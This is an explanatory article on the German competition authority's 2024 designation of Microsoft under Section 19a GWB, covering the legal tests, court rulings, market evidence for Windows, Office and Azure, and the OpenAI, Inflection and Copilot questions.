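# The Bundeskartellamt's designation of Microsoft under Section 19a

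## The two legal steps and how the Microsoft case was run

On 27 September 2024 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's national competition authority, found that Microsoft is "an undertaking of paramount significance for competition across markets". The phrase comes from Section 19a of the German Competition Act (GWB), which covers large digital companies whose power spans several markets. "Undertaking" is the legal word for a business. The authority announced the finding three days later in *Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB* (2024). The finding lasts five years and applies to Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries, so it covers the Azure cloud platform and the Copilot AI assistants as well as Windows and Office.

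During that time the Bundeskartellamt may prohibit particular Microsoft practices under rules that favour the authority more than ordinary competition law does, but it must open a separate case to do so. The finding, known as a designation, is a judgement about how strong Microsoft's position is and does not ban anything. The authority notes in *Proceeding against Microsoft* that it has not yet assessed the company's specific conduct.

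### Why Germany wrote a special rule

In an ordinary abuse case, a competition authority has to define a market, then show that the company dominates it and has abused that dominance. The company can then appeal, usually through two levels of court. The German case against Facebook over its handling of user data is the standard example of how long this can take. The Bundeskartellamt opened it in March 2016 and issued a prohibition in February 2019. Litigation, including a referral to the EU's Court of Justice, ran until July 2023, and the case ended only in October 2024. The federal government's evaluation of Section 19a, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), gives the total as eight years and seven months.

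Digital markets can move faster than that. Each new user may make a service more useful to the others (a network effect), and a company with more users also collects more data, so rivals can eventually have no realistic way to challenge an early lead.

The Bundestag's *GWB-Digitalisierungsgesetz* (2021) split enforcement into two steps. Under Section 19a, in force since 19 January 2021, the authority first decides whether a company is powerful enough to need special supervision. If it is, the authority can examine the company's conduct for the next five years without proving that power again. The law also removed a level of court, so appeals go directly to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling is final.

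### What a designation requires

A company qualifies only if it is active to a significant extent on multi-sided markets, meaning platforms that bring together at least two groups of users, such as the traders and shoppers on an online marketplace. If it passes that threshold, the Bundeskartellamt has to consider in particular:

1. whether the company dominates one or more markets;
2. its financial strength and its access to other resources;
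3. its vertical integration (how many successive stages of supply it covers itself) and its activity on markets connected in other ways;
4. its access to data that matter for competition;
5. how much other businesses need it to reach suppliers and customers, and how much influence over them this gives it.

Amazon and Apple both challenged their own designations, and both lost. The rulings settle most of what was unclear in the list.

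In *Amazon* (23 April 2024), the Bundesgerichtshof held that the authority must weigh the criteria together. A company need not meet all five, their order does not matter, and the authority may consider other factors. It must establish whether the company's resources and strategic position allow it to exert considerable influence on other firms' business, or to keep expanding into new markets.

Amazon had argued that this was not enough and that the authority also had to prove a concrete danger to competition. The judges disagreed because the five criteria cover a company's characteristics and capabilities, so a designation does not depend on whether the company actually uses its advantages to harm rivals. The authority has to prove danger only later, when it wants to prohibit something. The judges said that requiring this proof at the start would defeat the purpose of early intervention,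 and cited the bulk and length of the Amazon proceedings as evidence. Amazon also complained that the concept was too vague to be constitutional. The Bundesgerichtshof answered that courts already work with terms such as "abuse of a dominant position", and that this concept comes with five criteria to give it content.

Amazon also argued that Section 19a was aimed only at companies with a narrow kind of ecosystem, a set of products whose links make each more attractive or harder to avoid. On this reading, the products had to complement each other closely and be very hard for customers to leave. The court also included companies that run a platform and compete with the businesses that depend on that platform. Microsoft could have made little use of Amazon's argument, because its range of linked business software is much closer to the narrow definition than an online shop is.

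Apple challenged the threshold, arguing that more than 80% of its revenue came from selling devices and that Section 19a was meant for digital platforms. On 18 March 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof found in *Apple* (2025) that Apple's app stores and mobile operating systems are multi-sided markets. It is enough that a platform draws one group's attention to another or makes interaction between them technically possible, even if it does not broker sales. That reasoning suits an operating system like Windows, which connects computer users with the developers who write programs for it.

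The same ruling narrowed two of the criteria. Access to data counts only where the company can, both in practice and legally, collect and use the data. The first criterion covers only dominance in the strict legal sense, so a strong position does not meet it. The dominance requirement matters for Microsoft because the Bundeskartellamt described Windows as dominant on PCs but called the positions of Office and the server software "very strong". The list of criteria is open, so such positions should still count in the overall assessment.

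### What the authority can then prohibit

Once it has designated a company, the Bundeskartellamt may open follow-up proceedings, each aimed at a specific practice. The practice has to fall into one of seven groups in Section 19a(2):

1. favouring the company's own offers when it controls access to customers or suppliers, for instance by displaying them more prominently or pre-installing them exclusively;
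2. hindering other businesses on markets to which the company matters for access, for instance by making it harder for them to advertise or to reach buyers through other channels;
3. hindering competitors on a market where the company can expand quickly, for instance by making one product conditional on the use of another;
4. using data it has collected to raise barriers to entry or otherwise hinder rivals, for instance by requiring users to accept the combination of data across services without a sufficient choice;
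5. refusing or obstructing interoperability (the ability of products to work together) or the transfer of data, and thereby hindering competition;
6. giving other businesses too little information to judge the value of a service they receive;
7. demanding disproportionate benefits for handling another firm's offers, such as data or rights that are unnecessary for displaying them.

The third group departs furthest from ordinary abuse law because the company need not dominate the market in question. The authority can intervene while a designated company is still using its strength in other markets to build a position in that one.

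A practice remains lawful if it is objectively justified, but the company has to demonstrate and prove the justification. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *New rules on digital gatekeepers ramp up antitrust enforcement in Germany* (2021), by an author who was acting for a complainant against Apple, called it a "big gamechanger" that the authority does not necessarily have to find anticompetitive effects. This is broadly right, but the authority still has to show that the practice fits one of the groups, several of which include hindrance to competitors as an element. The Bundesgerichtshof added in *Amazon* that an order generally requires a risk that the company will begin or repeat the practice, unless the peculiarities of the digital economy call for earlier action.

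A designated company faces no new statutory prohibition until the Bundeskartellamt issues an order. It may still change its behaviour to avoid a case, and the government counts on that. The authority could legally have combined Microsoft's designation with a first prohibition but did not, and when it announced the designation it had not yet decided whether to examine any specific practice. In April 2025 the authority's overview, *Proceedings against large digital companies*, listed conduct cases against the other four designated companies and none against Microsoft.

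### From opening to final decision

The Bundeskartellamt opened the Microsoft case on 28 March 2023, more than two years after it received its new powers. By then it had designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon, and its examination of Apple was well advanced. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, cited Microsoft's long-standing strength in operating systems and office software, the growth of its cloud services, the success of its Teams video-conferencing software and recent integration of AI. The authority stressed that it was examining only Microsoft's position. If complaints pointed to a particular abuse, it would decide separately whether to pursue them, in consultation with the European Commission.

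The decision followed 18 months later. The authority published the full text in German, with a case summary, on 9 December 2024 (*Decision and case summary in Microsoft Section 19a proceeding published*, 2024). Microsoft did not appeal, and the designation is now final.

| Company | Designation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | December 2021 | None |
| Meta | May 2022 | None |
| Amazon | 5 July 2022 | Dismissed 23 April 2024 |
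| Apple | 3 April 2023 | Dismissed 18 March 2025 |
| Microsoft | 27 September 2024 | None |

Microsoft's designation took eighteen months, which is slow compared with the others. The Bundesregierung puts the average for the five designations at under one year and three months, so the other four took little more than 14 months on average. Alphabet's must have taken less than a year, since the law was less than a year old when the authority decided. Every case finished in under one year and ten months, within the two years that the legislature had expected. The decisions averaged 250 pages. These figures cover only the first step, and the follow-up proceedings have taken longer.

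The shorter route through the courts also made a difference. Amazon's appeal took one year and nine months and Apple's one year and eleven months, against more than four years for Facebook's under the old system. The government suggests that so few companies appealed because the legislature had made the aim of Section 19a so clear. For Microsoft, an explanation at least as good is that the *Amazon* ruling, issued five months before Microsoft's designation, had already rejected the most promising objections.

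An appeal can lengthen the time a company is subject to Section 19a, because the five years run from the date the designation becomes final, while the authority can use its powers before then. In *Digital platform regulation*, Beatrice Stange (2025), a competition lawyer in Düsseldorf, recounts that the authority brought two existing Amazon cases under Section 19a in November 2022, while Amazon's appeal was pending. Amazon was designated in July 2022, but its designation will not expire until April 2029. Microsoft accepted its designation, so its five years began almost at once, and the designation should lapse in late 2029 unless the authority makes a new finding.

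### Section 19a beside the Digital Markets Act

By the time of the Microsoft decision, the EU had its own law for the same companies, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has applied since May 2023. It lets the European Commission designate very large digital companies as gatekeepers. Stange sets out the main differences between the DMA and Section 19a. The Commission uses quantitative thresholds together with a qualitative assessment, whereas the Bundeskartellamt makes a qualitative judgement throughout. A gatekeeper must comply with a fixed list of duties within six months of its designation, without any further order. Those duties apply only to the services named in the designation.

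In the Bundeskartellamt's September 2024 announcement, Mundt noted that the DMA rules covered only Microsoft's Windows operating system and its professional network LinkedIn. They did not cover Azure, Office, Teams or Copilot. The German decision applies to the whole company, and Mundt presented it as a way to stop practices that the DMA did not cover.

Section 19a has a wider scope than the DMA, but it forbids nothing until the authority has chosen a practice, investigated it, heard the company's justification and issued an order. A DMA duty, by contrast, binds the gatekeeper from a known date, and the company must organise its own compliance.

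The Bundesregierung wants to keep both the DMA and Section 19a, and their difference in method is central to its case. It describes the DMA as rather rigid and Section 19a as able to cover practices and services that nobody has yet foreseen, including those built on AI. It also argues that the two laws pursue different goals. The DMA is meant to keep digital markets fair and open to challengers, while Section 19a protects competition from distortion, as the general ban on abuse does. On this view, Section 19a is "fast-track" competition law. Without it, the authority could still prohibit many of the same practices, but perhaps too late to matter. The ministry responsible for competition policy submitted this evaluation, as Section 19a requires, so it is not an independent assessment, and its figures on timing are its most reliable part.

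The main objection is that national rules like Section 19a fragment the EU market. A company that offers one product across Europe could face a German prohibition on top of its European duties, and other member states could follow with rules of their own. To prevent this, Article 1(5) of the DMA bars member states from placing further obligations on gatekeepers for the sake of fair and contestable markets. Article 1(6), however, leaves room for national competition law, and the dispute is about which of the two provisions covers Section 19a.

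The government replies that Section 19a differs in kind from the DMA and does not go beyond it. This is hard to accept without qualification, because the government's own best example of cooperation left Google with obligations in Germany that the DMA alone had not imposed. In that case, which concerned Google's data processing, the Bundeskartellamt worked closely with the Commission and obtained commitments that essentially extend a DMA duty to further Google services. The two authorities avoided contradictory demands, which answers part of the objection.

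Amazon and Apple both raised the conflict with the DMA before the Bundesgerichtshof. In *Amazon*, the Bundesgerichtshof classified Section 19a(1) as national competition law, which the DMA permits alongside its own rules. Apple argued that the question should at least be referred to the EU's Court of Justice, but the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed its appeal without referring it, so the Bundeskartellamt's power over gatekeepers rests for now on the Bundesgerichtshof's interpretation of the DMA.

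## Establishing Microsoft's position: Windows, Office, servers and Azure

In its September 2024 announcement, the Bundeskartellamt calls Microsoft's long-established Windows operating system dominant on PCs, and describes Office and Windows Server, also long-established, as very strong. Windows Server runs the shared computers on which an organisation keeps its files, databases and internal applications. Microsoft originally designed its products for PCs and servers that customers owned, but it has increasingly moved them to the cloud, where customers rent computing power and software over the internet. The authority sees Azure in a leading role in the cloud alongside Amazon Web Services (AWS), but does not call it dominant.

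The announcement contains no market shares. The best outside check is the investigation of cloud services that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed in July 2025. Its figures are worldwide or British, but they are useful for a German case. The Bundeskartellamt (2025) explained in its activity report for 2023 and 2024 that the software markets in its merger cases tend to span the European Economic Area or the whole world.

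### Windows and Office

Windows is the only product for which the authority claims dominance, the first of the statutory criteria. Independent figures support that claim. Kirkwood, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the CMA's Invitation to Comment*, report the CMA's finding that Microsoft had a 90–100% share of desktop operating systems worldwide in 2023, followed by Google with 5–10%. Apple's absence from second place suggests that the CMA left out macOS, which Apple supplies only with its own computers.

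The same academics cite a much lower figure from StatCounter, which estimates shares from website visits. That figure puts Windows at about 57% of desktop use in the UK in 2026, still well ahead of macOS. German law presumes that a company with a market share of at least 40% is dominant, so Microsoft would probably meet the threshold on either figure, although web visits are only a rough substitute for sales.

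The CMA found that Microsoft had a worldwide share of 80–90% in office suites. Almost all the Microsoft 365 customers it contacted said they were unlikely to switch, citing retraining, the loss of compatibility and the wish to use the same software as other companies. Given these figures, the Bundeskartellamt's description of Microsoft's position as "very strong" seems cautious. It had little reason to go further, since dominance in one market is enough to meet the dominance criterion.

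### Windows Server and the advance of Linux

The evidence on servers is less one-sided. Windows Server competes mainly with Linux, a family of operating systems with a common core. Some versions are free, while companies such as IBM sell others with support. The CMA's *Appendix R*, which sets out evidence on market power, contains several measures of the two systems' shares, and they differ widely:

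| Measure (worldwide) | Windows Server | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all servers, 2023 | 70–80% | 20–30% (IBM's Red Hat only) |
| Installed systems, all servers, 2022 | 40–50% | 50–60% |
| Installed systems, outside the cloud, 2022 | 70–80% | 20–30% |
| Installed systems, cloud, 2022 | 20–30% | 70–80% |
| New shipments, all servers, 2022 | 10–20% | 70–80% |

Revenue figures make Microsoft look bigger because they leave out free versions of Linux. A count of installed systems includes them but ignores how heavily customers use each system. Shipments cover only new installations, so they reflect the market's direction more than its current state. The 2022 figures also come from forecasts made that year.

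Linux's share is growing on both of the 2022 measures. Windows Server's share of installed systems fell from 50–60% in 2020 to 40–50% in 2022, and Microsoft told the CMA that Linux was now the market leader. The CMA accepted that Microsoft's share could shrink further as customers choose Linux for new work. It was less sure that Microsoft's market power would also shrink, because some customers may have tasks that only Windows Server can handle.

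Customers' answers give some support to that caution. All the Windows Server customers who told the CMA about their other systems also used Linux, so they knew how to run it. Yet some said they would be unlikely to leave Windows Server if its price rose by 5%, because they would have to rebuild applications, retrain staff or give up links to other Microsoft products. Others expected to move, but most would keep some of their work on Windows Server, and one said the change could take years.

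"Very strong" therefore seems right for servers that customers run themselves, but it would be harder to defend for the cloud alone, where most systems run Linux.

### From customers' own servers to Azure

The next step in the argument is that Microsoft's older strength helped it in the cloud, and the CMA found some direct evidence of this. The customers who used Windows Server in the public cloud (infrastructure that a provider rents to many customers) had all used it elsewhere before. Their most common reason for choosing it was that other software required it. Fewer cited staff skills, and only one mentioned what the system itself could do.

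This explains why Windows Server followed its users into the cloud, but not why they would choose Azure, since AWS can run Windows Server too. The Bundeskartellamt notes on its case page that Azure and the storage service OneDrive are often linked to other Microsoft applications. A company that already manages its staff accounts and documents with Microsoft has less to connect if it also rents its servers from Microsoft. Microsoft's licence terms for rival clouds may be a further reason, but these concern its conduct.

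Judging by Azure's customer figures, Windows still appears to matter a great deal on the platform. In 2023, 60–70% of Azure customers used Windows Server on Azure. Among customers who joined between May and December 2022, the share was 50–60% during their first year. Microsoft presented this as a sign that Windows Server was becoming less relevant, but the CMA replied that the share was still significant.

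Microsoft also submitted a count of Azure's virtual machines, the software-based computers that a cloud provider rents out. The share running Windows Server fell from almost half in 2019 to less than a third at the end of 2023. When the CMA instead measured hours of use by British customers, the Windows share stayed at 40–50% from 2021 to 2023. Azure evidently attracts many customers through Windows, but it also has a large Linux business, so the older products explain only part of its growth.

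UK market shares support the Bundeskartellamt's description of Azure as a leader. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision*, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the UK market in 2024 for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means basic computing power, storage and networks. Microsoft's share had grown since 2020, while AWS's had fallen. In platform as a service (PaaS), which adds ready-made tools for building and running applications, Microsoft had 20–30% and AWS 10–20%. Azure kept growing after the German decision, with revenue up 34% to more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, CIO Dive reported.

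### A range of products that rivals cannot easily match

The Bundeskartellamt puts Microsoft's range of products at the centre of the company's ecosystem. The range covers much of what a business customer needs, which the authority sees as a significant advantage over competitors that offer only one or two of the products. A rival with a better program for one task still has to persuade the customer to sign another contract and connect another system.

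Microsoft's products are also technically linked. Kirkwood and colleagues give the examples of Entra ID and Active Directory, identity services that control who may use which program, and Microsoft Graph, which passes data between Microsoft's applications. Microsoft supplies the cloud infrastructure, the operating system and the programs that run on them. This range, together with the technical links, fits the criterion of vertical integration and activity on connected markets.

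A broad product range does not in itself harm competition. In October 2023 the Bundeskartellamt cleared the purchase of LeanIX by SAP, a German supplier of business software. SAP was already strong in software for running a company's core processes, and LeanIX sold programs that map a company's IT systems. The authority examined whether SAP could push out competitors by selling the two together, but found too little evidence of this in a growing market with many suppliers. It can intervene in a merger only if it expects a significant impediment to competition, a condition that does not apply to designations.

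The authority uses Teams to show how quickly Microsoft can build a strong position in a new market. Microsoft already had a very large number of customers for its office software. For years it included Teams in their subscriptions, and it connected Teams to the calendars and documents they were using. These customers could therefore start using Teams without choosing a new supplier, while competitors such as Slack and Zoom had to win them separately.

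Teams is therefore good evidence of the capacity for expansion that matters under the *Amazon* ruling, though demand for video meetings soared during the pandemic and other suppliers grew as well. The authority did not have to separate the effect of the pandemic from that of Microsoft's capacity to expand, but it might have to in a case about Teams itself.

Xbox and LinkedIn have much less to do with office software, so existing customers and technical links explain less of Microsoft's success in gaming and professional networking. The authority connects Xbox and LinkedIn to a separate criterion, Microsoft's financial strength and other resources, and notes that Microsoft is one of the most valuable companies in the world. The authority's case page also mentions the purchase of the games group Activision Blizzard and lists the search engine Bing. Microsoft can afford to enter almost any digital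 market, but Bing has never come close to Google despite Microsoft's money and its control of Windows.

### Setting the rules and competing under them

Other companies also build on Microsoft's products. Developers of business software depend on the best possible compatibility with Windows, Office and Microsoft's other systems, and they have to accept the technical conditions Microsoft sets. In many cases Microsoft competes with these same developers. Its security product Defender, for instance, competes with CrowdStrike, whose software has to work on Windows computers.

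This double role fits the last criterion, influence over businesses that need the company to reach their markets. The *Apple* ruling, which came after the Microsoft decision, strengthened this part of the case. According to the authority's activity report, the Bundesgerichtshof held that Apple has such power over device makers, mobile networks and advertising businesses that need access to its ecosystem to reach users, as well as over developers who sell through its app store. On that reading, it should not matter that many developers sell their Windows programs directly to customers.

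Kirkwood and colleagues draw on the authority's case summary and put even more weight on technical control. They describe the main concern as the system requirements and programming interfaces (the agreed ways one program calls on another) that tie Microsoft's products together. They argue that Microsoft's presence at every layer, combined with strict requirements, creates a kind of power that differs from dominance in a single market. They were urging the CMA to take a similar view. The Bundeskartellamt's own announcement is more balanced, describing Microsoft's system as generally open and adding that outside products have made it more attractive. This openness helps developers, but every program they write for Windows also gives customers another reason to stay with it.

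In its announcement, the Bundeskartellamt makes no argument about access to data, and it can designate a company without one. The academics suggest one possible argument, which is that Microsoft's office, identity, security and device-management products give it information about organisations that competitors cannot easily collect. However, much of this information belongs to business customers, and after *Apple* it would count only to the extent that Microsoft can actually and lawfully use it.

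### How much German public administration relies on Microsoft

The authority calls Microsoft's products the standard for companies, public administration and private users in Germany. In a parliamentary question, members of the party Die Linke wrote that 96% of public administration staff in Germany work with Microsoft products every day. They took the figure from ZenDiS, a federal company that has an interest in showing reliance on Microsoft, because it promotes open-source software and offers an alternative office suite, openDesk.

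The Bundesregierung's reply of April 2026, *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen*, makes the number believable. It lists workplaces by ministry at the end of 2025. The entries add up to about 473,000 workplaces with Microsoft licences, more than half of them under the defence ministry, and about 13,000 that use only other software, nearly all of them at the Foreign Office. About 97% of the listed workplaces therefore have Microsoft licences. The list covers only the federal level and omits the Chancellery and the intelligence services.

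According to the members of parliament, federal spending on Microsoft services and licences also rose, from €74 million in 2017 to €204.5 million in 2024, and spending on licences alone reached €481.4 million in 2025. Before a Microsoft price increase in July 2026, the defence ministry expected to pay 27% more, but agencies with existing contracts expected no immediate change. Developers who want to sell to these offices can hardly avoid making their software work with Microsoft's.

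The reply also contains evidence that customers who rely on Windows and Office do not automatically move to Azure. The federal administration relies heavily on both products, but its standard workplace, which the government wants to provide for 240,000 staff by 2032, has so far not run on cloud services such as Azure.

### Quality, strong rivals and a test of position

Microsoft's success may mean only that customers like its products. They may prefer one supplier whose programs work together, and a company should not attract special supervision just because it improves its software by connecting it. In the cloud, Microsoft also faces rivals with enormous resources. Responding to the CMA's findings, Microsoft argued that the cloud market "has never been so dynamic and competitive" and complained that the CMA's recommendations left out fast-growing Google, according to its statement in Data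 Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). The law firm Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* also points out that cloud has no sole monopoly supplier, and names Alibaba, Google, IBM and Oracle as further competitors.

The argument that Microsoft succeeded through better products has little force against a designation, because the test concerns Microsoft's position, not how the company earned it. The CMA's evidence also gives reason to doubt that quality explains all of that success, at least for Windows Server, which customers chose mainly because their other software needed it. The quality argument would matter more in a follow-up proceeding, where Microsoft could use it to justify a particular link between products.

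The argument from rivals deserves more weight, because competitors limit what a company can do with its position. It would be a serious objection if the authority had called Azure dominant or relied on it alone, but the authority combined a leading cloud business with Windows, Office and the many programs that depend on them. AWS has no comparable position in PC or office software. Section 19a also allows several companies to have paramount significance at once, and the authority has designated the companies behind the three largest cloud providers in the UK, Microsoft, AWS and Google.

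Although such companies compete with each other, a smaller one would still find it hard to join them. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* quotes the CMA's finding of "substantial barriers to entry and expansion", especially in cloud infrastructure, where a new provider has to pay for data centres and networks and could recover little of that money if it failed.

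## How AI entered the finding: Copilot, OpenAI and Inflection

The Bundeskartellamt devotes only one paragraph of its September 2024 announcement to AI, but it makes a large claim there, namely that Microsoft's leading position extends to AI as well. If that is right, AI is a second example, after Teams, of the capacity to expand into new markets that the Bundesgerichtshof emphasised in *Amazon*. The argument has four steps:

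1. Microsoft's strength in the cloud allows it to form partnerships with highly innovative AI companies.
2. Microsoft offers these companies' models to its own customers as services on Azure.
3. It also builds the models into its own products.
4. Its assistant, Copilot, reaches people through software they already have.

The authority states the first three steps explicitly and gives OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as its example. On the fourth, it says only that Copilot is present in many parts of Microsoft's ecosystem. The claim that customers will adopt Copilot because it is already in the products they use is an inference, though the authority's account of Teams lends it some support.

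The announcement does not explain why a strong cloud would attract AI developers, but the likely reason is that advanced models need enormous computing power, which few young companies can pay for themselves. *The generative AI challenges for competition authorities* (2024) describes the usual exchange, in which the cloud company invests in infrastructure, sometimes designed for one partner, and in return may host the partner's models and use them in its own services. Microsoft, for example, developed a computer specifically to run OpenAI's models. In 2024 Microsoft was the models' exclusive cloud host and used them in Office 365, Windows, the Edge browser and the Bing search engine.

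It is hard to tell how much of Microsoft's position in AI comes from Azure and how much from its money, since it also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The distinction matters little for the designation, because financial strength is also one of the statutory criteria. It would matter more to a rival cloud provider, which might match Azure's technology but not the investment.

### OpenAI: influence that came too early to review

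In 2023, while the designation case was under way, the Bundeskartellamt examined whether Microsoft should have notified its partnership with OpenAI under merger control, the rules that require companies to submit certain deals for approval before completing them. The authority announced the result of this case, B6-34/23, on 15 November 2023. According to its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, Microsoft had no duty to notify.

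A duty would have required two things at once. Microsoft had to gain a "material competitive influence" over OpenAI, which is less than the control that EU merger law requires. The deal also had to reach the German transaction value threshold. This threshold exists for expensive purchases of companies with little revenue, and it applies if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. The authority found that the two conditions never coincided:

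| Date | Microsoft's involvement | Influence over OpenAI | OpenAI's activity in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Invests $1 billion and gains access to OpenAI's technology | Probably gained | Not substantial |
| 2021 | Deepens the partnership | Gained by now at the latest | Not substantial |
| January 2023 | Decides on a further multi-billion-dollar investment | No further increase | Substantial |

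The outcome depended on the events in the last row of the table. By early 2023 OpenAI was active enough in Germany that a further increase in Microsoft's influence could have triggered a duty to notify. The authority examined the new contractual and economic terms and concluded that the existing link had not become deeper. Although the investment was large, Microsoft already had considerable influence, and an investor can put in more money without gaining more say over how a company competes.

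The partnership is still subject to competition law. The authority does not regard the two companies as affiliated, so their agreements must comply with the ordinary rules on cooperation between independent businesses.

Mundt said the authority would have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence. Writing on LexBlog, a law firm expected a new review soon, since OpenAI now had significant business in Germany and Microsoft seemed likely to become more involved. In its activity report for 2023 and 2024, however, the Bundeskartellamt still said that a new review would follow only if Microsoft expanded its influence. A larger shareholding or stronger contractual rights could therefore lead to a review, but a looser partnership would not, even if it changed the market considerably.

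### Inflection: when hiring people amounts to a merger

The second case concerned Inflection, a start-up founded in 2022 that had developed its own AI model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Microsoft hired almost the entire team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also obtained a non-exclusive licence to use Inflection's intellectual property.

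Such deals, known as acqui-hires, are difficult for merger control because people are free to change jobs and a company does not own its staff. Microsoft relied on this point before the CMA. According to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*, it argued that the employees had chosen to resign and had signed individual contracts. It said it had acquired only "factors of production", which merger control did not cover.

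Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's team and secured the right to use the technology they had built. This makes it much harder to argue that the hiring was ordinary recruitment, an argument that might succeed if a company hired only a few engineers from a competitor. The Bundeskartellamt also examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection's shareholders. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it concluded that the hiring, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, was a de facto takeover because Microsoft had acquired Inflection's position as a competitor, even though Inflection continued to exist.

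The European Commission had reached a similar view. According to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), it found that Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. The Commission also took into account that what remained of Inflection planned to move into a different business.

The deal fell below the EU thresholds, so the Commission could not review it on its own authority. In July 2024 the Commission invited national authorities to refer the case. On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina/Grail* that a national authority cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. Two weeks later the Commission announced that it would take no decision, and the Bundeskartellamt had to determine whether it could act alone.

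The answer again depended on the transaction value threshold. Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, but the threshold also required Inflection to have substantial operations in Germany at the time of the takeover. The authority determined Pi's daily and monthly user numbers in Germany and checked them against Inflection's internal documents. It considered the numbers too low and closed the case in November 2024, two months after designating Microsoft.

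The authority had previously been reluctant to treat hiring as a merger. *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) describes the decision as a change of attitude. A LexBlog commentary calls it a significant broadening of the German definition of a merger and questions whether the interpretation would survive in court. The Inflection case could not settle that question because the authority issued no prohibition for Microsoft to challenge.

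It is also unclear whether a German review would have changed the outcome. The CMA, which did have jurisdiction, cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Noerr attributes this to the low use of Inflection's products. But an AI start-up's current usage may be a poor guide to how strong a competitor it could have become, and Microsoft's rivals and customers stood to lose that potential.

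### What a designation adds to merger control

In both cases the AI company had too little business in Germany at the relevant time. This problem recurs with start-ups whose value lies in their researchers and technology, because a large company can secure both before many people in Germany have used the product. In its comments on the activity report, the federal government cites OpenAI and Inflection as evidence of a gap in merger control. It wants to revise the German value threshold and is asking the Commission for a similar threshold at EU level.

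On 17 June 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof narrowed the gap a little. It ruled in *Meta/Kustomer*, a case about Meta's purchase of a software company, that the required level of activity in Germany is not high. Processing data about German consumers on behalf of other businesses can be enough. However, the court still looks at what the target currently does, so a laboratory with a promising model and no German customers would probably remain outside the rule.

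A designation avoids this problem because it does not depend on any deal. The Bundeskartellamt could count the partnership with OpenAI towards Microsoft's strength without deciding whether Microsoft should have notified it. In a follow-up proceeding, it could also examine how Microsoft uses a partner's technology, wherever the partner is based and however long ago the partnership began. If Microsoft offered a popular model on Azure only to customers who also bought an unrelated Azure service, merger control would not apply, but Section 19a(2) expressly mentions making one product conditional on another.

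A designation does not, however, oblige a company to notify its acquisitions. If Microsoft hired the staff of another AI start-up, the authority could review the deal only if it met the same jurisdictional test as before. The authority could address some of the consequences later, but it could not use the designation to keep the start-up independent.

### How far the argument depends on OpenAI

The loss of Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud host would weaken the second step of the authority's argument more than the third. While Microsoft was the exclusive host, a company that wanted to run OpenAI's models on a large cloud platform had a strong reason to choose Azure. Each rival cloud that offers the models weakens that reason, but Microsoft can still build them into Office and Windows for as long as its licence allows.

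The authority's reasoning would also hold if Microsoft and OpenAI worked together less closely because it refers to partnerships with innovative suppliers in general, with OpenAI only as the example. If Microsoft can replace one developer's models with another's and customers keep using Copilot, its strength lies more in Azure and its software than in any particular model. The authority has overestimated how much Microsoft's cloud and existing products help it if customers instead follow their preferred model to another provider.

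### Few customers pay for Copilot

Copilot's sales offer a partial test of the fourth step. In July 2026, Stegmüller, in *Microsoft 365 Business*, cited a Fortune figure that less than 4.5% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 customers were paying Copilot users. That is at most about 20 million.

The figure is evidence that customers do not automatically buy whatever Microsoft adds to Office. More than 95% of them had the software in which Copilot works but did not pay for the assistant. They may have found it too expensive or not useful enough, or preferred a competitor's product. An established customer base has not been enough to make Copilot as commercially successful as Office. "Leading position" therefore seems generous if it refers to customers' willingness to pay for Microsoft's assistant.

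But this is weak evidence about bundling. Teams came with the Office subscription, so customers did not have to decide whether it was worth an extra fee. The number of paying Copilot users reflects that decision and leaves out everyone who uses a version of Copilot at no extra charge. To judge the effect of bundling, an authority would need to know how many people regularly use the included versions and how many of them would otherwise have chosen a rival assistant.

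Microsoft could also move more of Copilot into the standard subscription and recover the cost through the general price. Uptake could then rise quickly even if customers' opinion of the product stayed the same. A competitor that sells only an assistant could not do this. A separate case would have to decide whether such a step would be unlawful, but the ability to take it is already part of Microsoft's position.

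Even 20 million paying users would be a large business for a start-up. Microsoft can also offer Copilot to the remaining customers again whenever it improves the product or renews a contract, while an independent supplier first has to get their attention. Low uptake in 2026 shows that Microsoft's advantage has limits, not that it is absent.

### Dependence on the cloud

Since the designation, the Bundeskartellamt has paid more attention to the first step, access to computing power. In June 2025 it held a meeting on AI with experts and businesses. According to Shoosmiths' *AI and competition law* (2025), they discussed the difficulties of competing with the major cloud providers, the market for AI models, data as a barrier to entry, and cooperation between AI and cloud companies.

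The authority later warned that large technology companies' presence across several markets could make smaller rivals dependent on them for cloud services and data (MLex, *AI markets must stay open in view of Big Tech's clout*, 2025). Mundt called it essential to identify possible abuses early. The warning concerned the industry, and the authority did not accuse Microsoft of any abuse.

According to the activity report, some large companies already supply much of what AI developers need, from chips and cloud services to data. A smaller developer may have to rent computing power from a company whose AI products compete with its own, and may then find it difficult to leave that company's ecosystem. The authority also sees that start-ups have produced promising models, which could bring new competition to markets that a few companies dominate.

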